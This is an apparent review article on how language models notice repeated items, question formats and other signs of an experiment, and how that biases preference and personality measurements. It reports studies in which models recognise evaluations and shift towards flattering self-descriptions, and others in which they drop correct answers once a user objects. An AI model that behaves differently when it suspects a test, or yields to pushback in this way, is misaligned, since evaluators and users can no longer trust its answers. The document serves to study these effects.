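# Whether language models notice repeated questions and other signs of an experiment, and what that does to behavioural results

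## How choice experiments on language models work, and what the model can see of them

A behavioural evaluation of a language model tests what the model does rather than how it works inside. Researchers send the model a text prompt, record its reply, and draw conclusions from many replies. Some evaluations measure ability, using questions with right answers. Others measure what a model favours, such as which of two jokes it rates funnier, which of two tasks it would rather do, or whom it would save in a road accident. These questions have no answer key, so researchers can only check whether the replies reflect anything stable by comparing them with one another. They therefore ask many questions, often about the same items in slightly different form.

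A person in such a session would soon notice the repetition. They might start trying to look consistent, or to give the answers the researcher seemed to want (psychologists call the cues that invite this "demand characteristics"). Whether a language model could do the same depends first on how much of the experiment it can see.

### From choices to preference scores

Choice experiments on language models usually force the model to choose between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a template to describe two states of the world as Option A and Option B, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to reply with a single letter. They drew the options from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and tested 23 models. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that picks the most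 informative pairs to ask about next.

Turning the letters into scores takes a statistical model. The two standard ones come from Thurstone (1927) and from Bradley and Terry (1952), and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces today's forced-choice work on language models back to them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one number, its utility *u*, and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the two utilities alone:

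$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}}$$

Dividing this by the chance of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives a simpler form, in which the log-odds equal the difference of the utilities:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = u_A - u_B$$

If the two utilities are equal, each item wins half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The researcher counts how often each item beat each of the others, then searches for the utilities that make those counts most probable. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and Mazeika and colleagues fit a version in which each outcome has an average utility and a spread. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the logistic and normal models as variants of the same scheme.

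This fitting typically assumes that all comparisons are independent of one another, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes. That assumption may not hold if a model can read its earlier answers while giving the next one.

### Why the same question comes back

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and, at ordinary settings, draws one at random according to those probabilities. A single reply therefore cannot show whether the model would choose an option 95% of the time or 55%. Repeating the question makes the estimate more precise. For an option chosen half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points after ten replies and 5 after a hundred.

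Repeating a question does not remove systematic error. If a model always picked the first option, that option would win every time, however often one asked. Researchers correct for this by counterbalancing, or showing each option equally often in each position. If standing first adds an amount *b* to an option's log-odds, the log-odds of choosing A are $u_A - u_B + b$ when A is first and $u_A - u_B - b$ when B is first, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the options' utilities. Averaging the two log-odds gives the difference in utility, $u_A - u_B$. Pooling the raw counts is more common but works slightly less well, because it keeps the direction of the preference but makes it look weaker. For example, if the utilities differ by 1 in A's favour and *b* is 2, A wins 95% of the time when it stands first and 27% when it stands second. Its pooled rate is 61%, compared with the 73% that the utilities alone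 would give.

The wording of a question and the labels on its options can also bias the answer, so careful studies vary those too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) combine all of these controls in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on four sets of 50 items: jokes, possible victims of a runaway car, US cities to compare by population, and radioactive isotopes to compare by half-life.

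1. Take each of the 1,225 possible pairs in turn and draw two different letters of the alphabet at random as labels.
2. Prepare four versions of the instructions by crossing two wordings of the question with the presence or absence of a role. For the jokes, the role is that of a comedian.
3. Under each version, show the pair in both orders. This makes eight prompts per pair, or 9,800 for the set.
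4. Send every prompt *M* times.
5. If the reply names one of the two letters, add a win for that item. Discard any other reply.

Crossing the conditions also helps trace the cause of an inconsistency. In any choice model with one utility per item and independent noise, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this rule than chance would produce in nearly all their data. Mixing wordings and orders might have caused this, so they recomputed the violations separately within each of the eight conditions, and the excess remained for every language model and every set of items. They propose that a language model can hold several preference orderings and use a different one from call to call.

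Whether or not that is right, each of their prompts contained a single pair, so the models could not have been reacting to repeats. Contradictory answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed anything.

### Fresh and shared context

In a fresh context, the model receives one item in a separate call, without the others. In a shared context, a single prompt or conversation contains several items, usually along with the model's earlier answers. Both designs can produce the same table of wins, so readers cannot always tell from a published table which one the researchers used.

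A model cannot detect a repeated question across fresh contexts unless something carries information from one call to the next. Answering a question does not change the model's parameters, and each reply depends on the text in the model's context and on random sampling. The first and thousandth presentations of the same prompt therefore have the same distribution of answers, provided nobody changes the model in between.

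OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells programmers that, by default, they must resend the whole history of a conversation with every request. They may write the model's earlier replies themselves, so an experimenter can invent and vary a past in which the model has already answered a question.

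Both companies also offer exceptions. Anthropic is testing message threads that keep the conversation on its servers, and OpenAI lets programmers attach a request to a stored conversation or chain it to a previous response. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a saved response enters a later call only if the programmer links the two. A link left in place by accident would turn a fresh-context study into a shared-context one, as would a notes file that an AI agent can read from one task to the next. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) is an example of the fresh-context design. It presents each question in eight arrangements and sends each arrangement as an independent request that includes no earlier answers.

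Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 20 tasks a model prefers. Twenty tasks give 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the researcher presents each pair in two orders and five wordings, each pair needs ten prompts, for a total of 1,900. When the researcher sends each prompt in a fresh context, the model sees only one comparison per call, so it never sees two versions of the same pair in the same context.

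When a researcher puts the same 1,900 prompts into one conversation, the model sees every pair ten times and every task 190 times. If the prompts come in random order, it is more likely than not that some pair has repeated by the eighteenth question. By the last question, the context contains 1,899 earlier questions and their answers. The ten versions of a pair are equivalent items (the same content in another form), because each differs in order or wording. Duplicate items, repeated word for word, appear when the researcher also sends each prompt more than once.

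Asking for ten answers in one conversation also affects the statistics, because the last nine may be copies of the first rather than separate draws, as they would be from ten fresh calls. The Bradley-Terry fit would still count all ten as independent evidence.

### Three routes to the design

A model could detect the structure of an experiment in three ways. One depends on questions sharing a context, so asking each question in a fresh context prevents it. Fresh contexts don't prevent the other two, which work within a single call.

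A model may have been trained on the study itself, since training data includes published experiments with their questions and results. Chawla and colleagues took their car victims from the Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, published in *Nature* in 2018. Even if a model has no record of being asked such a question before, its training data may still describe that experiment. Questionnaires written for people raise the same issue. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) compares 32 personal qualities adapted from five scales of self-concept, and restates each as a neutral phrase to remove any positive or negative slant. The rewording also removes the exact sentences that might have appeared in a model's training data.

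Finally, a model may recognise a test question by its format, since few people who want help write two labelled options and ask for a one-letter reply. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined how strongly a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, registers this format internally. She trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate standard test questions from ordinary user requests. She then had another model rewrite real user requests as test items, for instance with four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. The activations evidently reflect layout strongly, but this doesn't show that the model took the requests for a test, because layout and purpose always went together in the probe's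 training data. When Devbunova trained a probe on data that separated the two, the share of rewritten requests labelled as evaluation fell to 7.2%.

Models seem to rely on different kinds of cues depending on their size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as evaluation or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models below five billion parameters, task format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models of roughly 12 billion parameters and above, these fell to about 60%, while memory of known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. Another model sorted the stated reasons into categories, and they may differ from what drove the models' judgements of the prompts. The models tested are also far smaller than those of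 interest in most preference studies.

From a single prompt, a capable model might guess that a version with the options swapped exists, since such studies usually have one. Because each call starts in a fresh context, though, the model couldn't look up its other answer and copy it. Its answers could still agree without any memory if it adopted the same pose in every call, for example by always choosing what a conscientious assistant ought to choose.

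### Structure detection, evaluation awareness and contamination

Structure detection is the recognition of some feature of an experiment's design, such as a repeated item, a swapped order or a known paradigm. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than used in earnest. Papers define this second term differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and treats the propensity to think about this unprompted and act on it as separate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the term to models that condition their reasoning or responses on cues of being evaluated, so its definition includes a reaction to those cues. Training-data contamination means that the test material was in the text on which the model trained, and it does not require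 the model to recognise anything.

Each can occur without the others. Suppose a model in a long conversation remarks that a question about two holiday plans repeats an earlier one with the options reversed, and assumes the user forgot asking it. The model has detected structure, but it doesn't suspect a test, and the question wasn't in its training data.

Evaluation awareness occurs on its own when a prompt asks a single new question and states that the answer will be scored. Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Li and colleagues trace the first anecdotal report to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, which speculated that text in a retrieval task had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The model said this after a single prompt with no repeated items. But the out-of-place text was part of the experiment's design, so the remark is also close to structure detection.

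Contamination can affect a model's answer even when the model neither identifies the study nor suspects a test. Suppose its training text included a moral dilemma along with the answer most people gave. When given the dilemma, the model leans towards that answer, much as it would complete a proverb. This case is easy to confuse with the others in measurements. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cautions that apparent signals of evaluation awareness could reflect familiarity with benchmark data. Moving the dilemma into a fresh context would not remove this tendency, because the model learned the answer in training.

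## Noticing duplicated and equivalent items

When several questions share a context, the model can compare each new question with the earlier ones. The difficulty of spotting a match depends on what the researcher changed between the questions. Spotting a word-for-word copy takes no understanding, because comparing the text is enough. Other pairs share hardly any wording and match only because their answers lead to the same outcomes.

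### Six forms of one question

The table below shows one question in six forms, ordered roughly by how much each reveals about the repetition. The original reads: "Which task would you rather do? A: edit a poem. B: check a spreadsheet." Someone who would rather edit the poem answers A, and the last column shows what they would answer to each later version.

| Form | Second version | Reply |
|---|---|---|
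| Exact duplicate | Which task would you rather do? A: edit a poem. B: check a spreadsheet. | A |
| Swapped options | Which task would you rather do? A: check a spreadsheet. B: edit a poem. | B |
| Relabelled options | Which task would you rather do? K: edit a poem. T: check a spreadsheet. | K |
| Paraphrase | Of these two jobs, which would you pick? A: improving some verse. B: going over a sheet of figures. | A |
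| Reverse-scored item | Which job would you be happier to get out of? A: polishing a poem. B: checking the figures in a spreadsheet. | B |
| Logically equivalent choice | Your job today is to check a spreadsheet. A colleague who has a poem to edit offers to trade. A: accept. B: decline. | A |

A model that just copies its earlier letter looks consistent on the exact duplicate but contradicts itself on the swapped version. It has to follow the content to stay consistent across all six.

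Once a question is paraphrased, whether it is still equivalent to the original is a matter of judgement. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses 50 wordings of a single comparison question, including which of two cities a model favours, leans towards, would put first or would champion. A person might lean towards a city without wanting to champion it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts two questions as duplicates whenever they concern the same two options, so "Cats or dogs?" matches a question about a house full of cats or a house full of dogs, though many people who prefer cats would not want a house full of them.

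Test questions with right answers raise a similar problem. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) changes a sum about six flower pots into one about six picture frames at the same prices. The arithmetic is identical, but a reader could easily take them for two separate problems. People also often prefer to keep what they already have, so someone could decline the trade in the last row of the table and still like poems better. Different answers to "equivalent" items are therefore not always inconsistent, and a model that doesn't mention a match may not have considered the two questions the same.

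### Recognising a match when asked

Saying that a model "noticed" a repeated item could mean that it would identify the match if asked, that it mentioned the match unprompted, or that the match changed its answer. Each claim needs different evidence. To test whether a model can identify matches, a researcher shows it pairs of questions and scores its judgments. To measure how often it mentions them unprompted, the researcher needs transcripts in which nobody asked, and a count of how many contained a repeat. To show that a match changed an answer, the researcher compares the model's answer to a question that follows a copy of itself with its answer to the same question after unrelated text. Even then, the researcher has to separate recognition from the other effects of repeated text.

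Researchers already use automated systems to identify equivalent questions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* includes a prompt for judging whether two preference questions are "semantic duplicates". In its examples, "Classical music or jazz?" and "Jazz or classical music?" count as duplicates, but "Books or movies?" and a question about physical books and audiobooks do not. Using such a prompt assumes that a model can recognise equivalent questions, without measuring whether it can.

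*Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a system that conducts research interviews. One component drafts follow-up questions, and another checks whether each draft overlaps with something the interviewer has already asked. The checker flagged 221 of 3,690 drafts (6.0%), most of them paraphrases. For example, it matched a question about privacy risks for employees who use public language models with one about data-protection problems when staff use public generative AI. It accepted 207 of the 221 after one rewrite. These counts don't measure how many overlaps the checker missed or how many drafts it flagged by mistake.

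Capable models can very likely match paraphrases, since they also write them for researchers. He et al., for example, had GPT-4o reword their questions and instructed it to preserve the meaning. Whether models can match reverse-scored items and logically equivalent choices is harder to judge. I have found no controlled accuracy figure for any model across the six forms.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

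The most direct evidence that models remark on repetition unprompted comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes conversations in which the user repeatedly sends only "hi". In roughly the first seven turns, the model "observed and acknowledged the pattern". It then usually settled on a format, such as a serial story, a newsletter or a stream of fun facts, and elaborated on it for 50 to 100 turns. Many of the stories reached a climax at a round number, which suggests that the model was keeping count. It also often tried to get the user to say something else.

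Anthropic calls this its first study of such responses "at scale", but doesn't report how many conversations it studied or how often the model commented on the repetition. For earlier models, it reports only "anecdotal one-off testing". In that testing, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding, then replied "[No response]", and Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number in the sequence.

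The model detected the structure of these conversations, since it mentioned the exact repetition unprompted. The card describes stories and appeals for a different message, but no suspicion of a test.

Results from repeated greetings are much weaker evidence about a choice experiment. An unbroken run of identical greetings is about as conspicuous as repetition can be, whereas a duplicated pair of tasks might appear 80 questions after the original, among dozens of others in the same layout. The model could also answer the greetings however it liked, but preference studies commonly require a one-letter reply, and a model that follows that instruction can't add "you asked me this before". Unless the researcher also recorded the model's reasoning, the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the model failed to notice the repetition.

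We found no controlled measurement of how often models comment on a repeated, reversed or reworded question during a choice experiment. Newer system cards and unpublished transcripts may well contain the data for one. For now, the evidence that models remark on duplicates consists of a few anecdotes and one study that gives no denominator.

### Repetition without recognition

A model may change its answer to a repeated question even if it hasn't noticed the repetition, and the simplest cause is chance. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, apparently without showing them their earlier answers. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times.

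Small models, with two to eight billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently. Three medium-sized models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, reached 96% to 99% at their best settings. Consistency depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random each reply is. Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 but only 11% at 1.0. Researchers who see a small model reverse its answer to a duplicate question should compare that with how often its answer changes in fresh contexts.

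Repeated text can also affect answers systematically. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models each query twice in a row in a single prompt. They tested seven models that were popular in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question before the answer options and with the options first, for a total of ten tests per model and 70 overall. Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 tests and made no significant difference in the other 23. The threshold for significance was lenient (*p* < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 tests should have passed it by chance, and some of those would have shown lower accuracy.

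The proposed explanation is that most language models use causal attention, which means that the model's internal representation of each token (a small piece of text) can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a prompt lists the options "Paris" and "Rome" and then asks which city lies further north. When the model processes "Paris", it has not yet reached the question, so its representation of "Paris" cannot reflect what the user wants to know. If the whole prompt is repeated, the second "Paris" comes after the first copy of the question and can draw on it. Before it answers, the model therefore has a representation of each option that can take the question into account.

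Two of the results fit this account. Gains were larger when the options came before the question than when the question came first, as expected if options that come first lack information from the question. Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the length of a doubled prompt, and accuracy did not improve, so extra length alone cannot explain the effect. The largest gain came on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. In a single copy of that prompt, the model processes the names before it reaches the position requested. These results are not direct observations of attention, and the paper leaves that analysis for later research.

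Repetition helped much less when Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the prompt, in which case the model has already supplied the second copy. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) argues that this restatement refocuses the model's attention on the important parts of the prompt. *PARTREP* (2026) finds that appending only selected tokens preserves the benefit of a full copy. The benefit therefore seems to come from processing certain parts of the prompt a second time. This explanation doesn't require the model to notice the repetition, though it might do that as well.

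Repetition does not always help. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on three sets of reading-comprehension questions, using prompts in which only the question was repeated, appearing one, three or five times. Neither repeating the question nor adding paraphrases had a significant effect.

Part of the discrepancy may come from what the researchers repeated. In the main setting, the passage appeared only once, before the question, so the models could already use all of it when processing the question. Shaier and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the passage. If the attention account is right, this should help, because the models can then use the question when processing the passage, but accuracy hardly changed. The models were already close to perfect on one of the three datasets, but they had room to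 improve on the other two. Attention may explain why doubling a prompt helps on some tasks without predicting a benefit wherever text is repeated.

Long runs of repetition may also have other effects. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies how a model's predictions shift when the prompt is repetitive. The design is inspired by semantic satiation, in which a word seems to lose its meaning after many repetitions, but the paper does not claim that models tire as people do.

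In a choice experiment with a shared context, a model answering the second copy of a question can draw on the first copy, its earlier answer and everything in between, and any of these may change its answer. The tests by Leviathan and Shaier all used questions with right answers, and the model did not reply between the copies. No one has measured how much the same mechanism shifts preferences, which have no right answer.

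### What a repeated question might mean

Suppose the model does recognise the repeat. Its reply then depends on why the question seems to have come back.

- **It is a test of consistency.** The model gives its earlier answer again, even in cases where two fresh draws would have differed. The data make its preference look firmer than it is.
- **It hints that the first answer was wrong.** The model switches. In ordinary conversation people do ask again when they dislike an answer, so this would be a reasonable guess.
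- **The user made a slip.** The model repeats its answer, perhaps with a note that it has already replied, or asks whether the user meant to send something else.

When a model gives the same answer to a repeated question, researchers can't tell why from its choices alone. The model may suspect a consistency test, or it may assume the question was repeated by mistake. It may also have noticed nothing and answered from a strong preference, or copied the letter of its previous answer. A changed answer is easier to see, but it can also happen by chance. To learn how the model interpreted the repetition, if it noticed it, researchers need its stated reasoning or an experiment that varies the apparent reason for asking again.

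### What happens when someone asks again

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked open models short trivia questions, then varied the follow-up message while keeping the first exchange identical. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 119 of 200 questions right the first time. The table shows how many answers changed after four of the follow-ups.

| Follow-up message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
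|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again, and not to change the answer unless sure it was wrong | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| Confirmation that the answer was correct, with a request to give it again | 8 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |

A plain request to answer again changed the correctness of 16 answers out of 200. Telling the model that it was wrong, without offering an alternative, turned 71 of its 119 right answers wrong. This suggests that the implied judgement matters far more than being asked twice. However, the first message in the table is a poor stand-in for a duplicate question because it openly discourages a change. The message "Again, briefly." comes closer, but it refers to the question instead of repeating it. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, including models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the message that discourages a change turned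 0 to 12 right answers wrong and 0 to 11 wrong answers right, out of 200 each time.

Tran also followed up on 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking three more times in the same conversation corrected two of the answers, and asking the original question alone in a new chat corrected none. Since the model did no better when it couldn't see its earlier answers, its persistence in the longer conversation may have come from a strong tendency towards those answers rather than an effort to look consistent. Tran had the models pick the most likely token at each step, which removes most of the randomness in their replies.

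After an initial question, He and colleagues sent the same short follow-up nine times in a row: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% under "Think again", and that of GPT-4.1-nano fell from 31.5% to 19.1% under "You are wrong". Both models are old and fairly weak by current standards. GPT-4o was steadier.

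He and colleagues ran a control to rule out what they call "model fatigue". They presented 500 of the problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times with no comment added, and accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8% across turns. This is the closest available test of exact duplicates in a shared context, and it suggests that duplicates alone have little effect.

Stable accuracy can conceal a lot of switching, though, as the mathematical model in the same paper makes clear. Let $a_i$ be the share of right answers at turn *i*. Let $p_{TF}$ be the chance that a right answer turns wrong by the next turn, and $p_{FT}$ the chance that a wrong one turns right. The next turn's accuracy adds the right answers that survive to the wrong ones that change:

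$$a_{i+1} = a_i(1 - p_{TF}) + (1 - a_i)\,p_{FT}$$

Accuracy stops moving when gains equal losses, which happens at

$$a_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

If a model starts at 40% accuracy, with $p_{TF} = 0.15$ and $p_{FT} = 0.10$, then at each turn 6% of all questions go from right to wrong and another 6% go from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 40% even though the model changes its answers to at least 12% of the questions. The control condition therefore rules out a large net loss, but it doesn't show whether individual answers changed. Preference data have the same problem, because an option can keep its overall share of wins while the choices on individual pairs keep flipping.

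The formula also explains why GPT-4.1-nano gained roughly two points under all three follow-ups on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which it began at about 10%. He and colleagues suggest that random switching changed some of its wrong answers to right ones. Because the model had so few right answers to lose, random changes would tend to raise its score.

Models may also abandon a stated opinion when asked to think again. He et al. ran the follow-ups on GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of survey questions without right answers, and counted a model's first reply as the "correct" one. They report the same downward trend. Every model starts at 100% under this scoring, so any switching appears as a decline, whether the model moved towards a more considered view or changed its answer arbitrarily.

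The evidence on reworded questions is harder to interpret. In a further experiment, each follow-up gave one of the three challenges and then a new rewording of the problem, so the results don't isolate the effect of an equivalent item. Gemini 1.5 Flash's predicted long-run loss on the mathematics problems averaged about 4 points, compared with 12 when it received the challenge alone, possibly because the rewording gave it something to work on besides the user's doubt. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost far more, dropping from 80.4% to 50.0% under "You are wrong".

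The language of the replies offers some support for the idea that models treat a challenge as a correction. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with counterarguments to their answers, and the replies that changed the answer contained about six times as many phrases such as "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" as those that kept it. Models that had hedged more in their first answer were also more likely to change it. These are correlations, and a model might produce "you are right" as a polite way to introduce a change that had other causes. The user also supplied an argument, whereas a duplicate question in a choice experiment contains none. The model would have to infer any doubt from the repetition alone, and the small effects in Tran's experiment and in the control condition suggest that the models tested seldom did so.

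## Inferring from the form of the questions that one is being assessed

A model can recognise a questionnaire even if none of its items repeats. "Make friends easily", "Worry about things" and "Pay attention to details" are statements from a standard personality inventory. Any one of them alone could come from a horoscope or a job advertisement. When all three appear in one prompt, in the same clipped grammar and with the same request for a rating from 1 to 5, a personality test is by far the most likely explanation, and each further item makes it more likely. Recognising the test in this way is structure detection, and it leads almost directly to evaluation awareness because a personality test exists to assess whoever takes it.

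People who know that someone is assessing their character tend to describe themselves as calmer, kinder and more diligent than they are. Psychologists call this shift towards answers that others would approve of socially desirable responding. If language models do the same when they recognise an assessment, their answers to the same question will depend on how many other questions appear in the context.

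### Personality scores and the number of questions

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report such an effect. Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item questionnaire, answered on a five-point scale, that measures the Big Five personality traits of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low spirits). They split the questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and opened a new session for each batch, so a model needed 100 sessions at one item per prompt but only five at 20 per prompt.

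The table shows GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials. The last column gives the change in units of the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ on each trait.

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
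| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people generally admire, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift that large would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it.

All eight models in the study shifted the same way. To compare them, Salecha and colleagues used 10 items per prompt against one. GPT-4 moved by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, while the other five moved by between 0.18 and 0.48. Larger and more recent models tended to move further, though all eight are old by now. (The paper dates its experiments to August to December 2023, which cannot be right for the Claude 3 versions it lists, since their names carry a date in February 2024.)

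Salecha and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the questionnaire by showing them five randomly chosen items and asking where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. The models that recognised the survey more reliably also tended to shift more, so recognition may have caused the shift, but five models are too few to establish much.

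Salecha and colleagues obtained better evidence in a further experiment. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, then asked a single question. Its scores moved about as far as when it answered five questions at once without being told this. Because the prompt contained only one question, neither the extra text nor the model's answers to neighbouring questions can explain the shift.

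The reason for this effect is still unknown. When GPT-4 saw items one at a time, most of its average scores were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so it may have been giving noncommittal answers. Once it could tell that the items came from a personality survey, it would have a reason to describe a character, and a model trained as a helpful assistant would probably describe a pleasant one. That would produce the same scores even if the model were not trying to impress anyone.

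Salecha and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. They reworded every item in reverse, so that agreeing lowered the score. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, though by only 0.54 standard deviations, whereas a greater readiness to agree would have moved most of them the other way. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the temperature made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the models having memorised the items.

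How directly a question is asked matters, as well as the number of questions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, describes evidence that models avoid claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked about them directly, but reveal them in response to indirect prompts. The review treats this as another case of socially desirable responding. A researcher who asks one direct question per fresh context could therefore still get a flattering answer.

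### Pairing statements that sound equally good

If a model tends to choose whatever sounds good, one remedy is to make it choose between statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a questionnaire that does this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*.

1. Take a public inventory of 100 Big Five statements and drop the two about voting.
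2. Ask GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 to 9. Repeat this 30 times per model in shuffled order and average the ratings.
3. Consider every pair of statements that measure different traits. Have an optimisation program choose 30 pairs so that the largest gap in desirability is as small as possible. Each trait must appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits three times.

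In the finished questionnaire, the ratings of two paired statements differ by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9, the maximum. Another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", rated 1.00 and 1.02. The respondent says on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better, and by how much.

A short calculation shows why this should work. Let $\mu$ be how well a statement fits the respondent, $s$ how desirable it sounds, and $\delta$ how strongly the respondent wants to look good. When the respondent rates a statement alone, its answer depends on $\mu + \delta s$, so the wish to look good goes straight into the score. When it compares a left and a right statement, its answer depends on the difference:

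$$(\mu_R + \delta s_R) - (\mu_L + \delta s_L) = (\mu_R - \mu_L) + \delta(s_R - s_L)$$

If the two statements are equally desirable, the last term is zero for any $\delta$. Counterbalancing similarly cancels out a preference for the first position. To turn the comparisons into trait scores, Okada and colleagues fit a model derived from Thurstone's. In their model, each statement's utility depends on the respondent's traits.

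Okada and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with preset Big Five profiles. It answered as each person twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. It also answered in two formats, rating 60 statements one by one or comparing them in 30 pairs.

With single ratings, the instruction to impress shifted answers significantly towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, though the others were not necessarily zero and some models still showed a noticeable shift. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an advantage because the pairs were matched using their own ratings, and the other seven models may have seen larger gaps between the statements. However, GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings of 100 trait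 words each correlated at 0.95 with human norms, so the ratings were not peculiar to the two models.

Under honest instructions, scores from pairs generally followed the intended profiles less closely than scores from single ratings did. Most of the correlations for pairs were still 0.50 or above, which Okada and colleagues count as acceptable. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a person who is both very respectful and very calm may answer "about the same", and so may a person who is neither. Part of the loss may also arise because the paired format yields 30 answers and the single format 60.

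This experiment did not test whether models notice an assessment, because every prompt contained only one statement or one pair, and the shift came from an open instruction to impress. Matched pairs would probably also reduce a shift that a model makes without being told to, but Okada and colleagues didn't measure that. Many preference studies can't use matched pairs. If a researcher wants to know whether a model would rather gain resources or help a stranger, matching the options for desirability would remove the contrast they want to study.

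### Telling tests from real use

A personality inventory is unusually easy to recognise as a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how well models recognise tests in general. Nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and answered questions about whether each was an evaluation. Some transcripts came from tests and others from real use, and they covered both chat and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

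The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Li and colleagues report that the highest value in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. People did somewhat better overall, at about 0.92 according to Devbunova's account of the same study.

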